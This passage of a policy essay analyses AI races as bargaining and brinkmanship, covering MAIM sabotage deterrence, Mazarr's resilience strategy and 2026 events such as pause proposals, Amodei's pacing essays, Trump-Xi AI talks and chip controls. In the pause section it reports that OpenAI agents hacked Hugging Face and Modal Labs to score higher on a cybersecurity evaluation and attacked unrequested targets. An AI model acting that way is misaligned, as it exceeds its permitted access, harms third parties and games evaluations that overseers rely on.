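Even so, the rival has to let the inspectors in before it knows whether the challenger will cheat. If the challenger does cheat, the rival loses 15, because it has given up its secrets and must race anyway. If the rival thinks the threat is 50 per cent likely to be real, it should refuse when it puts the chance of cheating above about 28 per cent.

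Rapid progress could make such promises harder to believe. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that states keep many commitments because they expect to go on dealing with each other and could be punished later for breaking their word. Fast technological change could weaken this incentive, because a challenger that expected to be far ahead within a year would have less to fear from a rival it had cheated.

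### Why racing might make a good threat

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be ruinous. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Henry Kissinger had identified this problem by 1957. A faster AI programme, by contrast, brings revenue, scientific results and military tools, so a government could carry out a threat to race without ruining itself.

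A challenger that would lose slightly by racing for a year could still race for a month at a time. If g is 6, a year of racing leaves the challenger 1 worse off than doing nothing, so a full year's race is a poor threat. A month of racing loses only about a twelfth as much. Since a year under the agreement is worth 2, the month is worth trying if it has more than about a 4 per cent chance of persuading the rival. The challenger can then stop or try another month, as a climber can on Schelling's slope. In practice the steps may have to be larger, because companies plan data centres and long training runs well ahead, and a month's extra effort might change too little for anyone to notice.

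Shared danger could also give a weaker side some leverage. Schelling's small European power could not have beaten the Soviet Union, but it could have made the Soviet presence in Hungary more dangerous for both. A country behind in AI might threaten to release powerful models without safeguards, or to let AI systems design their successors with little supervision. The leading country could not protect itself from the results just by staying ahead.

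A weaker country can use AI progress as a threat only if its systems can cause a disaster beyond its borders. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the more advanced firm, so a laggard adds no danger until it catches up. A country far behind might also give up the race and lose its means of threatening the leader. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes some earlier research in which laggards give up.

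*Pause from behind losing heroically*, an online essay, went further and argued that a side that wants to survive should pause when it is behind. In May 2026 its author mostly withdrew the argument, having decided that it assumed that progress would be smooth and that a short pause would be enough to solve alignment. If a pause by the laggard wouldn't make the leader's AI safe, the laggard has less reason to pause and the leader has less reason to offer it anything in return.

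### Getting the other side to lower its risk first

An exchange in a 2019 open thread on AI alignment came close to describing this kind of bargaining. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it by questioning the comparison between AI accidents and nuclear weapons. He repeated the objection that August in an AI Impacts interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He argued that nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it.

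One participant in the thread replied that each side would most like to build powerful AI successfully itself, would next prefer that the other side do so, and would least like anyone to build it wrongly. If going a little faster reduces safety only a little, each side may keep accepting slightly more risk to get ahead. The participant compared this to a dollar auction, in which the losing bidder also has to pay, so two people can end up bidding more than a dollar for a dollar.

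Another reply questioned whether the race had to end that way. Suppose one team's project has a 99 per cent chance of disaster and its rival's has a 98 per cent chance. If the first team promised to give up, its rival would have time to be careful and might bring the risk down to about 1 per cent. If the first team values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9, its expected value is about −0.09 if it gives up and about −8.9 if it wins the race at its present level of risk.

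The first participant accepted this but saw that it led to a new contest. If both teams know that one of them should give up, each wants the other to do it, because the team that stays in gets to build the AI. The situation then resembles a game of chicken, in which each side tries to force the other to lower its risk first.

This has the main features of brinkmanship, including a danger that falls when one side concedes, but here it falls only because the winner slows down. If the rival kept its risk at 98 per cent after the first team left, the first team would still lose about 8.8 by giving up, almost as much as by staying in. Nobody in the exchange explained how to force the other side to concede first. The obvious way is to look reckless, as in other contests of resolve, but a team that convinces its rival it will accept any risk also gives the rival good reason to doubt that it will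 be careful after winning.

Shah's original objection applies to threats to cause a catastrophe on purpose, but not to Schelling's method of raising the *chance* of one, which requires that both sides would suffer. Shah later narrowed his point in an online discussion of the interview, arguing that a race needs a technology that one side can use to harm the other without harming itself. He said a dangerously misaligned AI never meets this condition, unlike nuclear weapons when only one country had them.

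He also expected the fear of extinction to make rivals much more careful, even if they thought the first to build AGI would "win the universe". According to AI Impacts, he expected no clear finish line, because the balance of power would shift gradually as capabilities improved. If he is right, there may never be a moment when one side has clearly won and can safely relax, which would make a promise to slow down after winning even harder to rely on.

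### When a threat comes true but changes nothing

A threat to do something profitable is easy to believe, but the rival may expect the challenger to do it even if the rival gives in. Suppose the rival in the inspection example thinks the challenger is 90 per cent likely to speed up if it refuses and 80 per cent likely if it accepts. The rival expects to lose 11.3 by refusing and 13.2 by accepting, so it refuses even though it believes the threat.

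The challenger could make its message clearer by doing something its companies would not do on their own. For example, it might lift a legal limit on training and offer to restore it once the inspectors arrived. But if the limit had served the challenger's own interest, lifting it would hurt the challenger, and the rival would again have to wonder whether the threat was a bluff. If the challenger benefited from lifting the limit, the rival would wonder whether it would ever be restored.

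The state making the threat may also not control the pace of its AI progress. Ferguson compares the leading American AI companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, and thinks a regulator would have as little control over them as the FBI had over the real Mafia in the 1950s and 1960s. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to voluntarily submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release.

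Ferguson's comparison overstates how helpless the government is, since Washington had chosen not to regulate and could choose otherwise. But a rival deciding whether to accept inspection would look at the powers the government already had. Weak control might make the threat more believable, because companies could speed up whatever the president wanted, but it would also make the promise less believable, which was the French general's problem at Fort William Henry. A government that wanted to bargain with the pace of AI would first need the power to slow its own companies, and would need to show its rival that it had that power.

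### Teaching the rival to hurry

Even a successful threat may leave the challenger worse off later. The rival lost 6 by accepting inspection and would have lost 12 in a race. If it expected two more demands, each losing it another 3, it would lose 12 either way and gain nothing by giving in to the first. It could also prepare for the next threat by building more computing capacity, hiding its data centres or finding other suppliers of chips. Each of these steps would make a later agreement harder to verify or a later race faster.

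A challenger that exaggerates its abilities to seem more threatening can do harm even if it never speeds up its own development. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an actor that overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, which makes a disaster more likely than if it had known the truth. Nuclear rivals that exaggerated their resolve hoped to make the other side more cautious, but exaggerating a lead in AI may make the other side less cautious.

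The rival might also respond outside AI. Ferguson considers how Beijing may have seen Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, that let an attacker crash any computer running the system. Anthropic expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson suggests that President Xi Jinping might fear an American attack while the United States held such a lead, and decide to move first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist.

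This is Ferguson's guess about Xi's reasoning, and he offers no direct evidence that Chinese leaders are considering such a move because of Mythos. But Mythos was a commercial model with no demand attached. If it could cause that much alarm, an explicit threat to train a stronger model would probably cause more, and the rival might act before it had worked out whether the demand was acceptable.

### How a threat of sabotage differs

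The best-known proposal for using threats to manage an AI race is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued for in their 2025 strategy. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the rival's project. Unlike a shared accident, which nobody chooses and which harms both sides, sabotage is a deliberate act against one side. A state that threatens it also wants to stop its rival's progress, while the challenger in the inspection example threatens to speed up its own.

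The two kinds of threat can overlap, because sabotage might start a war that neither side wants. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the reasoning behind MAIM as a series of steps in which China acts to avoid losing its power and the United States then backs down rather than risk a third world war. This is close to Schelling's brinkmanship, with war as the shared danger rather than loss of control over AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends that states plan sabotage of increasing severity and keep talking about what would provoke it, partly to prevent a misunderstanding from starting such a war.

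### Mazarr's case for reassurance

When danger builds slowly, rivals can take the small steps that brinkmanship needs, but it doesn't follow that they should. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr also expects the danger to grow gradually, but he thinks resilience, reassurance and keeping level with rivals in AI suit such a danger better than brinkmanship, intimidation and enforced limits.

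Mazarr first distinguishes a sudden danger, which either arrives or doesn't, from dangers that accumulate. MAIM assumes that one country might leap to superintelligence and dominate everyone else, but Mazarr expects many smaller steps, spread unevenly over a longer time. AI may become superhuman in one field but make much less difference in another. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex and too subject to chance for great intelligence to produce equally great results. Even where AI brings large gains, people will need years to confirm discoveries and manufacture products. Developers will probably also need several new approaches to training, which would make progress even more uneven. On this view, no single moment will give either country complete power over the other, so neither has good reason to attack to prevent one.

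Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter as much as the facts, since a government that expects a sudden defeat may act on that expectation. But he sees little sign of such an expectation so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a slower contest, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

Mazarr expects a long chain of separate emergencies. A criminal group might use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or an AI system might do serious damage without being told to. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from the other great power, and none would give either country control of the world. Threats between Washington and Beijing would do little to stop a terrorist from using an AI model or to fix a faulty one.

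His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI abilities in ways that suggest a plan to dominate.
- The United States would gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and build ways to detect misuse and loss of control early and trace attacks to their source.
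- It would keep investing in AI, and in the society that has to use it, so that it never fell far enough behind to consider something desperate.
- Most important, it would make itself harder to hurt. It would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, prepare essential services to run through disruptions and work on keeping AI under control.

The last part is meant to reproduce what Mazarr regards as the true source of nuclear peace. Each superpower could strike back after an attack, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. He thinks MAIM does the opposite by building the first strike into the system. He and two RAND colleagues had already criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively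 for a danger point that neither can identify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing for superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM, and that agreed ways of signalling and checking would reduce them.

Mazarr mainly argues against threats of sabotage, but much of his argument also counts against threats to race. According to a ChatGPT summary of his strategy, which he approved of, brinkmanship risks making the dangers worse by encouraging secrecy, arms racing and instability in a crisis. The inspection example has the same weakness, because the rival might respond by hiding its work or speeding up, which would make the danger harder to see and stop.

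Other RAND work partly supports him. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, and its strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Root adds accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. If shared danger alone can lead rivals to cooperate, a government that deliberately increases it may prevent an agreement it could have reached without a threat.

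Resilience makes a side harder to bully but also less eager to slow down, a drawback that Mazarr doesn't dwell on. By reducing the damage from a disaster, it raises the side's critical risk, as missile defence does in Powell's model. In the inspection example, a rival that could cut its losses from a catastrophe by three-quarters would rather race than accept inspection, just as the sceptic would. The effect would be small for the worst outcomes, since preparation would do little to limit the harm of human extinction. It could be large for power cuts, cyberattacks and other disasters that a well-prepared country could survive.

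Under his plan, each government would also reassure its rival while investing enough never to fall far behind. To the rival, that investment may look just like racing. The promise not to attack would ease the fear of sabotage, but not the fear that the next model will be much better than expected.

The greatest uncertainty is whether progress will stay gradual, since automating the last few per cent of AI research could speed it up sharply. Mazarr concedes that a single decisive threshold could change how both governments behave, though he believes his strategy would still soften some of the disruption. A threat to race would work less well than his strategy in that case, because it depends on the rival having time to see the danger grow, decide that inspection is the better choice and let the inspectors in before the next step proves fatal.

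## Have governments and companies bargained this way?

If anyone has used AI progress as a threat, there should be evidence of it in what people said and did. The best period to examine is the second half of 2026, when AI companies proposed several ways to slow down and the American and Chinese presidents met twice.

### How to recognise brinkmanship

The clearest sign of such bargaining would be a threat by one party to speed up AI development unless another met its demands. A second sign would be a party deliberately raising the shared danger, for instance a developer dropping a safeguard where its rival could see, with no commercial reason to do so. A concession would also count if a party made it out of fear of a catastrophe, and not simply because it was losing the race or getting something in return.

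Each sign can mislead by itself. A threat to outspend a rival is tied to pace but doesn't require a shared danger. A company that stops because its own work frightens it hasn't conceded anything to anyone. In brinkmanship the signs appear together, because one side uses the shared danger to make its rival meet the demand.

| | Brinkmanship | Ordinary race | Search for mutual assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
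| What a party says about pace | It will speed up unless the rival gives way | It must go fast because the rival does | It will slow down if the rival does |
| What it does about the danger | Raises it where the rival can see | Accepts it as a side effect, or denies it | Lowers it and lets outsiders check |
| The reputation it wants | Willing to risk disaster | Ahead | Reliable |

An offer differs from a threat in what happens after a refusal, though the two are easy to confuse because "we will slow down if you do" implies "we won't if you don't". If a company already going at full speed offers to slow down and its rival refuses, the company carries on as before, and the rival is no worse off than if the offer had never been made. A threat leaves a rival that refuses in more danger than if no threat had been made, as in the inspection example, where refusing set off a race.

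Some of the evidence may be secret, as the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey was in 1962. Governments could also have exchanged private threats over AI, but that is a guess until a record of one becomes public.

### A pause and a letter

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic made an early proposal in June for a worldwide agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of new frontier models. Anthropic's concern was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight.

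The next slowdown was real but involved no agreement. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for its new abilities.

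OpenAI's pause doesn't fit any of the three patterns. The company stopped because its own systems had alarmed it. No rival had demanded a pause, and Altman didn't ask for anything in return. The episode suggests that a bad enough scare can make a leading developer stop for a time without a promise from its competitors, which is more than Tan's model of preemption would predict.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also described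 the letter as a request for help in case a slowdown became necessary. When Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August, it had 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Employees of competing companies signed this letter together and addressed it to their own government, so it is hard to read as one rival pressing another. They were worried about competitive pressure while automation was speeding up AI research, like people who are caught in a race and would like a way out.

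Company staff who signed the letter asked Washington for tools to slow AI development that didn't yet exist. The lack of those tools was a real obstacle to any bargain over pace, even if a sceptic could answer that signing required no sacrifice because companies could go on racing in the meantime. A government could also use the same tools to make threats, although nobody who signed the letter proposed that.

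### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the OpenAI incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that if slowing down gave alignment research an extra year or two, it could greatly reduce the danger.

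Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needed government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. On the third, he stressed that it would be hard to check whether other governments were complying.

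This is close to what someone looking for mutual assurance would do. Fudenberg and Koh had also suggested such evaluators, so that news would travel faster between rivals. In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four outside groups. Anthropic's example may not have been the only reason, since the White House had recommended similar steps in the meantime.

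Amodei's terms for China were less even-handed. He wanted pacing to preserve the American lead, and he wanted Washington to seek coordination with Beijing without loosening its controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could see these terms as a request to accept second place, as the experts in *Global Times* did. The terms put pressure on Beijing through the fear of falling behind, but Amodei never proposed making AI more dangerous if China refused.

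Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thought the September debate was as much about competition with China and the deadlock in Washington as about how little even experts understand AI. Demis Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's call, which the Speaker of the House rejected.

President Trump responded on 29 September by signing an accord with the leaders of six technology companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord fits an ordinary race with some safety measures added, because the companies accepted some precautions but didn't agree to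 slow down, and the president neither threatened a rival nor offered one anything.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

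The gap between those waiting periods roughly measures how far Anthropic would go alone. It would wait two weeks whatever its rivals did, and another 46 to 76 days if the law made everyone wait. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma wouldn't wait at all unless something forced it to. One that wants to stop but doubts its rivals will might wait briefly by itself and offer to wait longer if they did too. The gap could have other explanations. For example, a company may start with a short wait to find out how it works.

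The six-week delay looks like the bigger sacrifice, but outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to set the company back much. An evaluator inside the company might be able to say whether it would have started training sooner without the promise.

Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Both statements would be odd from someone practising brinkmanship. In Schelling's account, such a person needs the rival to believe that the danger is partly outside anyone's control, and gains nothing by announcing when they would quit.

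Under Anthropic's stated strategy, companies compete to look careful, which is very different from competing to look fearless. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts better recruits and its competitors copy it to keep up. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. The evidence that this works is mostly his own account.

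Yet the same essay contains the standard argument for racing. Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He used a rival's possible progress to justify his own company's. His position combines assurance towards other American companies with a race against China, though he would need Beijing's help for the last of his three steps.

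The essay won little support outside Anthropic, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, here presumably by burdening smaller competitors. If Sacks is right, the proposal is meant to gain a commercial advantage, and its talk of danger helps to win support for it. Anthropic's steps on its own are slight evidence against that reading, because a company interested only in burdening others wouldn't need to delay its own model, but the rise in its share price weakens this evidence. Sacks made no threat or counter-offer, and his dispute was with Anthropic rather than with China.

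### Agreed limits and an argument about measurement

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

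Altman and Brockman were offering to accept limits on the condition that everyone else did too. Agreed limits would give all the companies the same places to stop on Schelling's slope, though they wouldn't show how dangerous the next step down was. If a company went past a limit without permission, the others could see that it had broken the agreement. Players in a stag hunt need this kind of assurance about each other.

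Altman and Brockman said they would give up superintelligence to keep control, which also sets a maximum on the risk they claim to accept. In a contest of resolve, stating that maximum would be a mistake, because a bolder rival could raise the risk to that level and wait for them to quit. Among companies trying to trust each other, the statement is reassuring if true. But it is easy to make while no limit exists, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing.

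The companies would need a common metric, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can make it more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

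The objection matters because, with a poor measure, each company could stay under the shared limit on paper while its models grew more dangerous, and each would suspect the others of doing so. Anthropic did give OpenAI something OpenAI had asked for, and gave up some secrecy to do it, though a more suspicious reader might say that Anthropic was finding technical reasons to avoid a limit proposed by its main competitor. The disclosure is also risky if rivals who discover they are nearly level cut back on safety, as the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues predicts.

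OpenAI and Anthropic argued over how to verify a slowdown, and neither said it would speed up if the other refused. Their exchange is the best evidence in the 2026 record of a search for mutual assurance, but it fell well short of an agreement and involved no Chinese company.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments had begun more cautiously. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States at first made no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting, in the view of Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). When the Washington summit opened, WPLG's *The Latest* (2026) reported that Trump also wanted China to use its influence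 with Iran, and that Xi wanted a halt to American arms sales to Taiwan.

The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the dialogue and the channel. None of the reported results would limit how fast either country develops AI.

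An incident channel would remove some of the uncertainty that brinkmanship relies on in Schelling's theory. If an AI system from one country started attacking computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. Governments that wanted to frighten each other with the risk of losing control would have little reason to build such a channel, although nuclear rivals have valued similar links for managing crises they had started themselves.

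The channel was probably not a concession made out of fear, though fear of a catastrophe may have helped to put it on the agenda. Both sides got the same thing and gave up little for it, and no report describes either giving way to a demand about the pace of AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit short on breakthroughs and contrasted Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who insisted that it develop under human control. Trump might have been bluffing to look bold, but he might also have meant it, and nothing in the record points to a bluff.

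On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected the cooperation the dialogue had seemed to promise. Then in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and talked about superintelligence without settling what it meant. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

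The two sides described the meeting differently. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the account of the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI always under human control. It also has Trump listing super intelligence with farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation, which sounds more like trade than safety. Neither man is reported as offering to slow down. The *Qiushi* essay published three days earlier had also warned about loss of control without asking for slower development, so Beijing publicly supported human control and more talks but proposed nothing on pace.

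US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would limit what armed forces let AI do, however capable it is. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

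That last argument is the one Washington used most often in 2026. The Treasury had already said in September that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. It gave China's expected behaviour as a reason for America's own, as people do in a prisoner's dilemma or a preemptive race. A believer in brinkmanship could compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, but a threat needs a demand, and the Treasury didn't name anything China could do to change the American pace. If Beijing had offered to pause, the offer would have tested whether Washington meant what it said.

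### Chips as a bargaining item

Export controls are the one part of the AI rivalry that the United States and China clearly did bargain over. DigiChina's *Forum* on the May summit describes six months of mutual de-escalation after the confrontations of spring 2025. The United States eased some limits on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. Each government gave up some of its ability to hurt the other's industry by withholding something that industry needed.

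This dispute involved familiar kinds of economic coercion and compromise. A shortage of minerals or chips harms particular industries in predictable ways, and a government can start or end it by decree. Neither government had to leave anything to chance, and the dispute wasn't about how dangerous AI might become.

Before the May summit, Beijing also wanted Washington to roll back tariffs and export controls and to stop arming Taiwan, Asia Times reported. Beijing doesn't appear to have offered slower AI development in return, and no source shows that Washington asked for it. Amodei did want coordination on the pace of AI development, but he argued for keeping chips out of the bargain.

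The chips on offer may not have been worth much to Beijing. The US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none by the time of the Asia Times report, because Beijing was urging companies to prefer Chinese chips. In November Bessent still saw few orders. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind, but Beijing was unlikely to give up much for permission to buy chips it was discouraging its companies from buying.

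On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened the controls again and restricted the chips that Chinese companies could rent in data centres abroad. The reports don't link the new limits to any demand about AI safety, though the timing suggests they could have been meant as pressure before the talks. They came during a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a Chinese national, and Washington had been arguing internally about chip policy. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, treats the controls as one of the disputes that the presidents left unresolved, and the analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw them as a strain on US-China relations.

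Even if Washington did mean the November limits as leverage, they would be a poor example of brinkmanship. Export controls are meant to slow the rival down. If they work, they reduce the number of developers near the frontier, and they hurt China whether or not AI is dangerous. They might still add to the shared danger by making Beijing hurry to build its own chips or trust American promises less, but that would be an unwelcome side effect for Washington.

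A future deal could exchange chips for restraint, for instance by letting China buy better chips if it accepted inspectors in its data centres. This would be harder to arrange than the deal over Cuba, because advanced chips would help China to race if the deal broke down, whereas removing the missiles from Turkey made neither superpower better able to threaten the other. Washington would therefore want the inspectors in place first. Beijing would want the chips first, after a year in which the limits had been loosened and then tightened. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027.
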